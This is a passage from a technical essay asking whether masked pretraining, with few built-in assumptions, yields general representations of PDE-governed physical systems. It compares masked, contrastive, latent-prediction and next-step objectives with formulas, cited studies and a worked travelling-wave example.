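# Does masked pretraining, with few built-in assumptions, learn more general representations of physical systems?

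## The claim that fewer built-in assumptions give more general representations

Masked pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. A program hides part of each example, often most of it, and the network learns to predict the hidden values from the rest. Researchers developed the method on text and images and have since applied it to physical systems such as fluid flow and heat diffusion. One argument for using it there is that predicting hidden values assumes very little about the physics, so the network should learn a representation that is useful for many equations and tasks. A narrower training task, on this argument, would teach the network only what that task requires.

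The systems in question obey partial differential equations (PDEs). A PDE is a law for how a field, meaning a quantity with a value at every point, changes in space and time. The temperature u along a thin metal rod, for instance, obeys the heat equation:

∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x²

A point on the rod warms up if its neighbours are on average warmer than it is, and cools if they are cooler. The coefficient ν, a constant that is larger for copper than for steel, sets how fast this happens. Predicting the temperatures in a particular rod also requires its starting temperatures (the initial condition) and a rule for its ends (the boundary condition). The boundary condition may keep the ends at a fixed temperature, insulate them so that no heat gets out, or join them so that the rod forms a ring, which physicists call periodic.

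Researchers are interested in a general network because simulating physical systems takes so much computation. Almost no PDEs of practical interest have solutions that can be written down, so scientists compute approximate solutions on a grid, step by step. Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) report computing times in *The Well*, a public collection of 15 terabytes of simulations. One run of sound waves crossing an uneven material took about a quarter of an hour on 64 processor cores. Simulating the outer layers of a red supergiant star took two months on 80 nodes of a NASA supercomputer and produced 29 trajectories, each a record of one system as it evolves. A neural network that imitates the solver can run much faster, but it needs solver output to learn from, and *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) identifies the computation required to produce that output as the bottleneck for practical use.

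Using one network for many equations would spread the work of training across them. There is some reason to hope this can succeed, because equations share parts. Diffusion describes both heat spreading through a rod and dye spreading through still water, and advection describes both wind carrying smoke and a river carrying silt. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) gives shared structure such as diffusion and advection as the reason knowledge from one set of phenomena might transfer to another.

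### Encoders, probes and the word "unlabelled"

Pretraining means training a network on a stand-in task before using it for the task of interest. The pretraining objective expresses the stand-in task as a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. After pretraining, researchers keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input, such as twenty snapshots of the rod, into a list of numbers called the representation.

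To find out what the representation contains, researchers can freeze the encoder and train a small model, called a probe, to predict a quantity such as ν from the encoder's output. Alternatively, they can fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on the new task. Fine-tuning can add information that pretraining left out, so the frozen test is a cleaner measure of what pretraining achieved. But even an encoder with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input, so a careful experiment includes one as an untrained control.

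Pretraining on unlabelled photographs saves effort because photographs are plentiful and labelling them takes human time, but in PDE work "unlabelled" has two meanings. In *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (2026), an unlabelled example is only an input to the equation, such as an initial condition, and the solved trajectory is the label. In *Masked Autoencoders are PDE Learners*, the work that brought the claim to PDEs, Zhou and Barati Farimani (2024) use the solved trajectory as the unlabelled example, and only the coefficients or the name of the equation are missing.

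Masked pretraining on simulated data still needs the simulations, which take a lot of computation. It does not need the coefficients, but whoever ran the simulations already knows those because they chose them. In laboratory or satellite recordings, the coefficients may be unknown. Zhou and Barati Farimani acknowledge that physics lacks abundant unlabelled data. They offer this as a possible reason why pretraining directly on forecasting has worked better for forecasting than pretraining on a stand-in task. Any saving in computation from a masked encoder therefore depends almost entirely on reusing it, and so on whether it is general.

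### Inductive bias and where it comes from

A learner that is given two temperature readings from a cooling cup of coffee and asked to predict a third could fit a straight line through them, a curve that flattens out towards room temperature, or infinitely many other curves. The readings alone don't determine which to choose, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

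Every learning algorithm needs some inductive bias. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) explains that, according to the no-free-lunch theorem, any learning algorithm will generalise better on some kinds of data and worse on others. Anyone who claims that a method has "few" assumptions should therefore say which ones it leaves out.

Some of the bias comes from the architecture, the design of the network. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole input, which assumes that neighbouring points interact by the same rule everywhere. This is a good assumption for heat moving through a copper rod. In a rod that is half copper and half steel, the rule changes at the joint, and the assumption starts to hinder the network.

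Bias also comes from data. A network already trained on thousands of cooling curves will tend to draw the flattening curve through the two coffee readings, even though nobody built that preference into its design. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) defines an inductive bias as independent of the observed data, whereas *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts training data as a source, alongside the architecture and the training algorithm. The wider definition suits pretraining, because data from the first stage act as an assumption in the second. That assumption can be a bad one, as in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), where researchers pretrained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated two-body orbits. They then searched for a formula that matched its force predictions and found F ∝ m₁/eʳ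 instead of Newton's F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

The training objective is the remaining source of built-in assumptions. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the loss function the most salient example of a bias in how a learner searches for its solution. Suppose training rewards a network for giving the same representation to a film of a swinging pendulum and to the same film started half a second later. The network can easily do this by discarding where the pendulum is in its swing and keeping what the films have in common, such as the pendulum's length. The claim about masked pretraining is mostly about biases that come from the objective, although its history begins with architecture.

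### From images to video to equations

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into square patches and fed them to a transformer, in which every patch can exchange information with every other. Each layer of a convolutional network is built to combine information from nearby positions and to treat every position the same way. The vision transformer has much less of this structure built in and has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. With 1.3 million training images, it finished a few percentage points behind convolutional networks of comparable size. With 14 million to 300 million, it approached or beat the best results of the time. The group concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", though their results support this only for the larger datasets.

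Two years later, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) extended masked pretraining to video in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*. They hid 90 per cent of each clip, trained a plain vision transformer to restore the missing pixels, and reported strong representations with "almost no inductive bias" on spacetime. By this they meant that the network had no components designed specifically for time, and that the random masks ignored which patches were adjacent in space or time. The exceptions they named were the division into patches and the codes that mark each patch's position.

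Zhou and Barati Farimani applied the idea to PDEs, first hypothesising that masked models may generalise well because hiding large portions of the data leaves them with "very low inductive bias". They added that masking assumes no prior physics and uses no feature peculiar to one equation, so the same procedure applies to heat, waves or fluids. In the appendix they made the claim more firmly, crediting "minimal inductive bias" for the masked encoder's better average score in a small comparison. The other models were networks that predict the next state and a contrastive encoder, which learns to place related samples close together and unrelated ones far apart.

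Feichtenhofer and colleagues reported that masked pretraining on video learned good representations *despite* few assumptions, and they attributed the lack of assumptions to the plain network and the random choice of patches. In work on physics, Zhou and Barati Farimani cite them for a stronger claim, that hiding so much of the input causes the low bias and that the low bias leads to wide generalisation. The video results do not establish that. They even suggest the reverse for the masking ratio, the share of the input that is hidden, because a high ratio is itself an assumption about how much the data repeat themselves. Feichtenhofer and colleagues explain the success of a 90 per cent ratio by the redundancy of video, in which successive frames look much alike, and they describe the high ratio as their method's main opportunity to exploit that redundancy.

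### Three premises

Taken apart, the argument needs three things to be true:

1. Masking adds few assumptions of its own.
2. Fewer assumptions make a representation useful more widely.
3. The rival objectives discard or neglect information that other tasks need.

The alternatives to masked pretraining are similarity-based objectives, which give related samples similar representations, and next-step prediction, which predicts a system's next state from its past states. Any one of the premises can be false while the others are true.

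Whether masking adds few assumptions depends partly on what counts as masking. Zhou and Barati Farimani also enlarged their training data by shifting and transforming solutions according to symmetries of the equations. This step uses knowledge of physics, although a masked autoencoder (a network pretrained by masking) can work without it. *A Physics-Informed Fourier-Wavelet Transformer for Multiscale Computational Fluid Dynamics Surrogate Modeling* (2026) proposes a masked model intended to generalise better across boundary conditions and equations, but it uses physical constraints to help choose what to hide. The success of such a model would be weak evidence that making fewer assumptions helps.

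Some evidence from vision supports the link between few assumptions and wide usefulness. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removed even the patches, fed single pixels to a transformer, and got better results than baselines with locality built in. Results from language models fit the claim less well. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small transformers after replacing the fixed curve that each unit normally applies to its input with curves tuned to one dataset. Only 128 numbers carried over from the tuning to the final training. The tuned networks beat the standard ones on all seven datasets of text, code and mathematics, so the general-purpose design was not the best choice for any of them.

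Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard design on language and code, which fits the claim that fewer built-in assumptions give more general representations. However, curves tuned on language generally helped on code and did no harm on mathematics. The content of the built-in assumptions seems to matter at least as much as their number, so counting them may be the wrong measure.

Small datasets are a further difficulty in physics. The vision transformer needed tens or hundreds of millions of images to overcome its lack of built-in structure. Zhou and Barati Farimani pretrained on roughly ten thousand samples in one dimension and twelve thousand in two, and the datasets in *The Well* contain between 8 and 10,000 trajectories each. A trajectory holds many snapshots, but they are far from independent. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the general rule that smaller samples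 and harder problems call for stronger inductive bias. By that rule, physics is an unpromising field for models with few built-in assumptions.

A model can also share one encoder across physical systems and still have built-in assumptions about each. In *HotPOT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined one encoder for several families of equations with a separate predictor and a fixed numerical update rule for each family. Averaged over 24 comparisons at matched size, their model's forecasting error was about half that of an earlier model whose specialised parts all had the same design. The researchers also point out that training on more kinds of equation does not always help. When the earlier model's developers expanded a training mixture from six datasets to twelve, errors rose on some of the original tasks.

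The premise about rival objectives is the hardest to judge by reasoning alone. Similarity-based training discards whatever differs between the samples it treats as related, as with the pendulum, but this loss doesn't matter if the goal is to estimate the pendulum's length. Next-step prediction may not lose much information either, since predicting the rod's motion from a short history requires at least an implicit estimate of ν.

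*PI-JEPA* (2026) restates Yann LeCun's opposing argument that reconstructing raw values wastes a network's capacity on irrelevant detail, and that a network should instead predict the *representation* of the missing part. This is called latent prediction, and the architectures built for it are called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*, found that latent prediction beat masked pretraining at recovering coefficients in all three fluid systems they tried. If that result holds up, retaining all the detail in the data is not obviously an advantage.

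### Four senses of "general"

"General" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Suppose an encoder has been trained on copper rods bent into rings.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Coefficients | A steel ring: same equation, smaller ν |
| Boundary conditions | A straight rod with insulated ends |
| Equation | Smoke carried by a steady wind, ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0 |
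| Task | Reading off ν, forecasting, or sharpening a coarse picture of the same ring |

Handling a new coefficient within the range of the training data requires little more than interpolation. A new equation may contain a term that was absent from the encoder's training data. The representation can fail on a new task, even with unchanged physics, if it lacks information the task needs. In every case, it also matters whether the encoder works as is or only after further training. For example, *HotPOT* tests the trained model directly on unseen physical conditions, but for a new family of equations it keeps the encoder, trains a new predictor and supplies a new update rule.

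Zhou and Barati Farimani test all four and claim generalisation only to "a limited set of unseen equations or parameters". Other studies are narrower than their titles suggest. Qu and colleagues pretrained a separate masked network and a separate JEPA for each physical system, so their comparison of the two methods is evidence about what a representation retains about one system, not about whether one encoder can serve several equations.

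Averages can hide these distinctions even when an experiment covers them. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five next-step model designs on eight kinds of dynamics, varying the complexity of the initial condition and the amount of change between snapshots. Unfamiliar amounts of change increased errors far more than unfamiliar initial conditions did, in the worst cases to seven to eight times the errors on familiar amounts. Pretraining made forecasts worse in 37.5 per cent of the combinations of design and equation. The researchers call the models "conditional rather than universal generalists". The benchmark measured only forecasting error, so it doesn't show how well the models would do at other tasks, where advocates of masking expect them to be weakest.

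## How masked, similarity-based and next-step objectives work

The same encoder can be trained with any of the objectives under comparison. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) trained one transformer design in seven ways. The methods differed in which part of the data the encoder received, what target its output had to match, and whether the loss compared raw values or representations. An objective's inductive bias comes from these choices.

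In the formulas below, x is an input such as a photograph or a short simulation, f is the encoder, and ‖a − b‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers, a and b.

### Masked reconstruction

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, set out the procedure for images that later work on video and physics adapted:

1. Cut the image into a grid of patches that don't overlap. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16.
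2. Remove a random 75 per cent of them, which leaves 49.
3. Feed only those 49 to the encoder, each with a code for its position.
4. Put a placeholder at every empty position and pass the full set of 196 through a decoder, a second and much smaller network that outputs pixel values.
5. Measure the squared error on the hidden patches and adjust both networks to reduce it.

With M as the set of hidden patches, |M| as their number, xᵢ as the true values in patch i and x̂ᵢ as the decoder's output for it, the loss is

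L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The training loss excludes errors on visible patches. Kaiming He and colleagues chose this for empirical rather than theoretical reasons, as accuracy fell by about half a percentage point when they scored all pixels.

After pretraining, researchers discard the decoder and give the encoder complete images. The encoder never processes placeholders during pretraining, so complete images, which contain none, are not unfamiliar input. Leaving out the placeholders also greatly reduces the encoder's computation during training. In the video version, Feichtenhofer and colleagues cut a 16-frame clip into 1,568 patches, each two frames deep, and the encoder processed only 156 of them.

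The encoder and decoder reconstruct the hidden values together, and the loss does not determine how much each contributes. The encoder could pass on little more than a copy of the visible values, leaving the decoder to infer the rest. Or the decoder could be so small that the encoder's last layers have to reconstruct the details. Experiments by He and colleagues showed signs of the second problem. A linear probe on the frozen encoder classified 65.5 per cent of photographs correctly when the decoder had one layer, and 73.5 per cent when it had eight. The researchers suggest that the last layers of such a network specialise in reconstruction, so a deeper decoder means the encoder's layers no longer have to. The difference almost disappeared when they fine-tuned the encoder.

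### Contrastive and invariance training

Similarity-based training has no decoder and reconstructs nothing. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, took a batch of N photographs and made two altered copies of each by cropping, recolouring and blurring. For any copy, the other copy of the same photograph is its positive, and the remaining 2(N − 1) copies in the batch are its negatives. A small extra network, the projection head, turns the encoder's output into a list z. The loss for copy i and its positive j is

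ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the most similar negatives count. With the group's usual batch of 4,096 photographs, the network has to pick the right copy from 8,191 candidates.

The network can reduce its loss by using any feature that identifies the right copy, even if that feature is not otherwise useful. Two crops of one photograph usually contain similar colours, and Chen and colleagues point out that the network can match them by colour alone. They recolour the copies to prevent this. Researchers therefore decide which properties the network may use when they choose the augmentations, and most of the prior knowledge in similarity-based training comes from this choice.

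Invariance training drops the negatives and only pulls related samples together. It then has an obvious failure, collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same list for every input. All pairs match perfectly and the representation contains no information. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, prevent this with two penalties. Let Z and Z′ be the outputs for the two halves of n pairs, each output being d numbers long:

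invariance(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖²

variance(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sdⱼ)

covariance(Z) = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²

loss = 25 · invariance(Z, Z′) + 25 · [variance(Z) + variance(Z′)] + [covariance(Z) + covariance(Z′)]

Here sdⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th output number across the batch, with 0.0001 added to the variance before taking the square root, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the i-th and j-th output numbers.

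When an encoder collapses, its invariance and covariance terms are zero, but every sdⱼ is only 0.01, so each variance term is 0.99 and the loss is 49.5. The encoder could avoid that penalty by outputting one number that varies between inputs, repeated d times. Every off-diagonal covariance would then be at least 1, and each covariance term at least d − 1, or 8,191 at the size Bardes and colleagues used. In their tests on photographs, training collapsed without the variance term. Accuracy was 57.5 per cent with the variance term but not the covariance term, and 68.6 per cent with both.

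The penalties make the outputs vary and keep them from duplicating one another, but they don't determine which properties of the input the outputs track. For a physical system, the outputs could track viscosity or the brightness of the recording.

The loss also acts on the output of the extra network, called the projection head, which researchers discard after training. Chen and colleagues added rotation to their augmentations and trained classifiers to detect it. The classifier identified the rotation 25.6 per cent of the time from the head's output, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and 67.6 per cent of the time from the encoder's output. Strictly speaking, then, training for invariance removes a property from the head's output, but the encoder may retain a good part of the information about it.

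### Latent prediction

Latent prediction keeps the gaps of masked training but fills them with representations. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, choose four target blocks in an image, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of it. They then take a much larger block as context and cut out any overlap with the targets. The encoder f processes the context. A second encoder processes the whole image, and its outputs sⱼ at the target positions are the values to predict. A predictor network receives the context's representation and a position, and outputs a guess ŝⱼ. With four blocks B₁ to B₄, the loss is

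L = (1/4) Σ_b Σ_{j∈B_b} ‖ŝⱼ − sⱼ‖²

The second encoder's weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights instead of being trained directly. In practice, this helps prevent collapse, though Bardes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody fully understood why such techniques work. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same idea to more than a million hours of video. According to *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), the loss in the video version uses absolute differences instead of squared ones.

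Assran and colleagues agree that masked tasks require less prior knowledge than learning invariance to hand-picked changes. Like LeCun, they object to ordinary masking because raw targets include irrelevant detail. Pixel reconstruction can also be combined with predicting representations. *Rethinking JEPA* describes a method that first trains one network to reconstruct pixels, then freezes it and trains another to predict its representations.

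For simulated physics, Qu and colleagues don't use masks. Their predictor takes the representation of a few consecutive snapshots and predicts the representation of the next few, and the VICReg loss compares the prediction with the actual representation. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replace the moving average with one penalty that pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points spread equally in every direction. They say this rules out collapse by design, but Major and colleagues often saw LeJEPA collapse on time series and gave it different augmentations in response. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, report that the trained representations don't have the intended shape and argue that the target is too strict. The choice of shape is evidently another assumption, and researchers disagree about it.

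Because the encoder also produces the targets, it can make the task easier by representing only things that are easy to predict. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) gives a simple example, using films of a dot moving over a background of random noise that stays fixed within a film and differs between films. An encoder that copies the background and ignores the dot gets a perfect score, even though it is useless. The prediction error is zero because the background is the same at the next moment. The variance penalty is zero because the background differs between films, as long as the noise is strong enough. The covariance penalty is zero because the background's pixels are independent of each other.

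The group then trained networks on a million such films. When the noise was fixed, latent prediction failed to track the dot, while pixel reconstruction still worked with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. When the noise changed in every frame, latent prediction did as well as reconstruction or better, and needed less tuning. An appendix to *H-JEPA* (2026) points out a gap in the argument, which is that a zero loss shows only that such an encoder is possible, not that training tends to produce it. The appendix also offers a stronger version of the argument.

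Contrastive prediction has the same weakness, which Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, traced to the choice of negatives. They used Sobal's moving dot and films of a real pendulum with added noise. When the negatives came from other films, a fixed noise pattern was enough to identify the right answer, and the probe's error on the pendulum's angle rose towards that of guessing. When they took the negatives from other moments of the same film, all the candidates shared the noise pattern, so it no longer identified the right one, and the encoder recovered the angle. This works only if each film is long enough to show a wide range of the system's states.

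### Next-step prediction and rollout errors

Next-step prediction is the closest of these objectives to what a conventional solver does. The network F receives the last n snapshots of a system and outputs the next one. McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Physical Surrogate Models*, use 16 snapshots and the loss

L = ‖F(u_{t−n+1}, …, u_t) − u_{t+1}‖² / (‖u_{t+1}‖² + δ)

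where δ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. Dividing by the size of the answer prevents systems with large numerical values from dominating the training. The network never receives the coefficients, so it has to infer their effect from the history.

To forecast further ahead, researchers feed the network's prediction back in as input and repeat, which produces a rollout. Small errors grow into large ones along the way. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) explains that this happens because training measures the loss on true states, while in a rollout the network works from its own predictions. These may look unlike anything in its training data, and its real error can then far exceed the training loss.

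*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) analyses how the errors build up. If e is the error that each new step adds, and a is the most by which the network can stretch a difference between two inputs, the error after n + 1 steps satisfies

Eₙ₊₁ ≤ a · Eₙ + e

If each prediction step multiplies the existing error by at most a and adds at most e, the bound on the error after fifty steps is 50e when a = 1 and about 1,160e when a = 1.1. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. An accurate network must amplify them too, so training cannot remove this error growth.

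A common partial remedy is to train on short rollouts. *FluxNet* (2026) adds the error after P steps to the error after one step, and treats the intermediate predictions as fixed inputs. The network therefore trains on inputs that contain its own errors. However, such training made the networks in *Small Models, Strong Priors* less accurate over a single step. McCabe and colleagues trained only to predict one step ahead.

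### One wave under every objective

A single travelling wave shows what each objective requires an encoder to retain. What follows is an illustration worked out by hand, not an experiment. The wave is

u(x, t) = A sin(k(x − ct) + φ)

and it obeys the advection equation, ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0. A is its height, k sets the distance between crests, c is its speed, and the phase φ says where the crests are at the start. Take A = 1 and k = 6.28, which puts the crests one unit apart.

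To predict the next snapshot, a network has to move the current one to the right by c times the time step Δt. Suppose its estimate of c is wrong by 0.1. The predicted wave then sits 0.1Δt away from the true one, and the difference between them is another sine wave, with amplitude

2A sin(k · 0.1 · Δt / 2)

For a step of 0.01, the error's amplitude is about 0.006. If a masked network makes the same mistake about c while filling in a hidden patch 0.5 time units from the nearest visible snapshot, the amplitude is about 0.31, fifty times larger, and the squared error is about 2,500 times larger.

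Next-step training therefore provides only a weak signal about the speed. If c = 1, a network that copies the last snapshot makes an error of amplitude 0.063, so its squared error is already 99.6 per cent lower than if it had predicted zero everywhere. Learning c can remove only the remaining 0.4 per cent. With perfect data and endless training, the network would still learn c, because both losses are lowest at the correct speed. But measurement noise of 0.01 in every value makes an error of 0.006 hard to notice, though not one of 0.31.

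Masking's advantage here comes from the time gap, so a forecasting network trained with steps of 0.5, or on rollouts of fifty short steps, faces exactly the same 0.31. A long gap also helps only while the system remains predictable. A sine wave is always predictable, but the details of a distant patch of turbulent flow may be impossible to infer, and the network would learn little about the coefficients from its errors there.

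Masked and next-step objectives both need the phase as well as the speed, because an encoder's output can't be used to reconstruct or predict the wave without the position of its crests. Similarity-based training can omit either the phase or the speed, depending on the augmentation. Shifting a film of the wave sideways by a distance s changes the phase to φ − ks but leaves A, k and c the same. An encoder that gives both films the same representation must discard the phase but can keep c. The variance and covariance penalties push it to record something that differs between waves, but that could be A or k instead of c.

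A camera on a cart moving at speed v uses the coordinate x′ = x − vt, in which the same wave has speed c − v. If each copy in a pair comes from a cart with a different random speed, an encoder that gives both copies the same representation has to discard c. This is a problem for someone who wants to estimate the wave's speed, but not for someone who only needs the spacing of its crests. Both changes are symmetries of the advection equation or of its family, and researchers use such symmetries to build more physics into an objective.

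Latent prediction, by contrast, becomes trivial if the encoder records only A, k and c, which never change during a film. The encoder can also record the phase, which advances regularly by kcΔt, but the loss doesn't require it to. This tendency to encode whatever stays constant was a problem in Sobal's films, but it could be an advantage in physics, where the coefficients are usually among the constants. That may be part of the reason Qu and colleagues found latent prediction better than masking at recovering coefficients. The encoder would also record irrelevant constants, such as a smear on the camera lens.

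Taking negatives from within the same film, as Gulati and Nemenman did, would stop the model from using the smear to identify the right answer. But c is also the same throughout a film, so the model couldn't use it that way either. Knowing c would help only indirectly, for predicting where the crests will be next.

### When a hidden patch is easy to fill in

The 2,500-fold difference depends on the network having no information from any closer point. Kaiming He and colleagues chose a high masking ratio because, when few patches are missing, a network can fill the gaps by extending the visible neighbours without learning much about the image.

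In the wave, suppose one instant is hidden but the same position is visible a time h earlier and a time h later. Averaging those two values requires no knowledge of c. The error has amplitude A(1 − cos(kch)). For c = 1, the results are:

| Gap h on each side | Error from averaging the neighbours |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 |

At the shortest gap, this crude method is more accurate than a next-step forecast whose speed is off by only 0.1. At the longest gap, its error is as large as the wave itself, so the network has to learn how the wave moves.

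The masking ratio determines how often a hidden patch has a visible neighbour. In a film of a one-dimensional system, most patches have four neighbours, two in space and two in time. If the program hides 15 per cent of patches at random, which He and colleagues give as the typical ratio for text, about one hidden patch in 2,000 has all four neighbours hidden too. This rises to 32 per cent of hidden patches at a masking ratio of 75 per cent, and to 66 per cent at a ratio of 90 per cent.

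The right masking ratio also depends on the physics. If the wave slows to c = 0.1, averaging across the gap of 0.25 gives an error of just 0.012, so a mask that sets a demanding task for a fast wave sets a trivial one for a slow wave. Feichtenhofer and colleagues describe an extreme case in video, where all T frames of a clip are identical and showing a random 1/T of its patches reveals most of the picture. A flow that has settled into a steady state would be just as easy. Applying one ratio to many equations therefore sets tasks of very different difficulty.

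Random masks can also let a network fill in a hidden patch without using the wave speed c. Some patches from the same instant are usually visible, and for a pure sine wave the network can fit a sine curve through those alone, so it might never have to use c. Messier fields are harder to complete from a single instant, but the shortcut can still work in part.

### The choices hidden inside masking

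Masked pretraining doesn't require researchers to specify which changes to the input the model should ignore, or to supply a governing equation. They still have to choose a masking ratio, patch size, mask shape and error measure, and each choice favours some representations over others.

The masking ratio reflects a guess about how redundant the data is, as the slow wave shows, and its effect depends on patch size. If a hidden patch is much narrower than the distance between crests, the model can easily fill it in from the values at its edges. A patch that spans several snapshots captures the wave's motion, so a single visible patch can reveal the speed. The encoder receives features smaller than a patch only through the fixed-length list that represents the whole patch.

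The shape of the mask determines which shortcuts the network can still use. Feichtenhofer and colleagues compare four shapes on video and find that the choice affects the results. Hiding scattered random patches leaves visible neighbours on all sides. "Tubes" hide the same positions in every frame, so the network can't copy from an earlier moment at the same place. Qu and colleagues describe tubes as the usual way to extend masking to data that vary in time. For the wave, a tube leaves the crests visible as they pass on either side, and the network has to work out the delay, which is the distance divided by c. Large blocks hide neighbours in both space and time.

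The remaining mask shape hides whole frames. If the hidden frame is the last one, masked reconstruction is the same as next-step prediction, except in how the computation is split between encoder and decoder. The two objectives differ in which part of the data they hide, and hiding a random part is as much a design choice as hiding the end. This makes it hard to treat masking as the objective with few assumptions and next-step prediction as a narrow alternative.

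Squared error on raw values also assumes that large features matter more than small ones. If the wave has a fine ripple of amplitude 0.01 added to it, leaving out the ripple produces only one ten-thousandth of the squared error that leaving out the main wave would. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), a survey, describes an analysis by Lippe and colleagues, which found that next-step training with squared error neglects components of small amplitude. *ReAl* (2026) reports the same loss of fine structure and adds a second network to restore it. Masked reconstruction usually uses the same loss function, so it has the same bias. When the visible patches allow several completions, squared error is lowest at their average, which is often a blur that doesn't satisfy the governing equations.

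Rescaling can change these priorities, but it doesn't remove them. He and colleagues also tried subtracting each hidden patch's mean from its values and dividing by their standard deviation, which improved their results on photographs. In the wave, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the height, A, so the network can fill in every patch correctly without recording it. For the advection equation, only the height is lost. In Burgers' equation, a standard test case in fluid dynamics, taller parts of a wave travel faster, so removing the height from the target also removes part of what determines the motion.

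## What theory says about the bias in each objective

A learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise at all, as Tom Mitchell argued in 1980. For example, if a box has three on-off switches and a lamp, the switches have eight settings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which settings light the lamp. Trying five settings rules out all but eight of these rules. For each untried setting, four of the remaining rules light the lamp and four don't, so a learner with no preference among them has learned nothing about the untried settings. Gordon and desJardins, who build on Mitchell's definition of bias, therefore treat choosing a bias as a critical task for any intelligent system.

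*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s, which states that every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right on average across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. Taken at face value, this would rule out general representations.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that the average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and almost all of these are noise. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most one bit string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, yet real datasets compress well. They also rearranged tables of flight delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. They could still prove that the networks would generalise, which they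 attribute to a general bias toward simple solutions. They argue that a learner that can express many solutions, with a mild bias toward simple ones, can do well on a wide range of real problems.

Simulated physics data is extremely compressible, because a solver's source code, a few coefficients and an initial condition are enough to regenerate a simulation with millions of values. But a network won't necessarily find this short description. The transformer trained on two-body orbits, for example, predicted them without learning Newton's law.

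### What "minimal bias" can mean

If every learner needs preferences, "minimal bias" cannot mean having none. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends "soft inductive biases", which leave all solutions available but favour the simpler ones. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that a strong bias need not make a model less universal, because a preference for some functions does not prevent a network from learning others. A preference still has to suit the problem. In the experiments in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), networks with a stronger preference for simplicity did much better on simple targets, but their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex.

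Masked pretraining has a soft bias in this sense, since it rules out no representation. But an encoder's output size and training time are limited, so the features that an objective favours displace others.

Another possible standard is worst-case error on tasks that aren't known in advance. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) cites the LeJEPA result that an isotropic Gaussian representation is minimax-optimal for probing, meaning that it minimizes this error. By that standard, the least biased representation weights all directions equally. The result does not determine which physical quantities those directions represent, and reconstruction strongly favors some quantities over others.

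### Reconstruction and high-variance features

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, analyse a linear encoder V that turns an input x into K numbers. One linear map, Z, rebuilds the input from them, and another, W, predicts a label y. The combined loss is

L = ‖WVx − y‖² + λ‖ZVx − x‖²

summed over the data. When λ is very large, only reconstruction counts, and the best encoder keeps the K directions in which the data vary most. This is principal component analysis, a standard method of compression. When λ is close to zero, the encoder keeps whatever predicts the label. The two encoders coincide only if the directions of greatest variance are also the ones that matter for the task.

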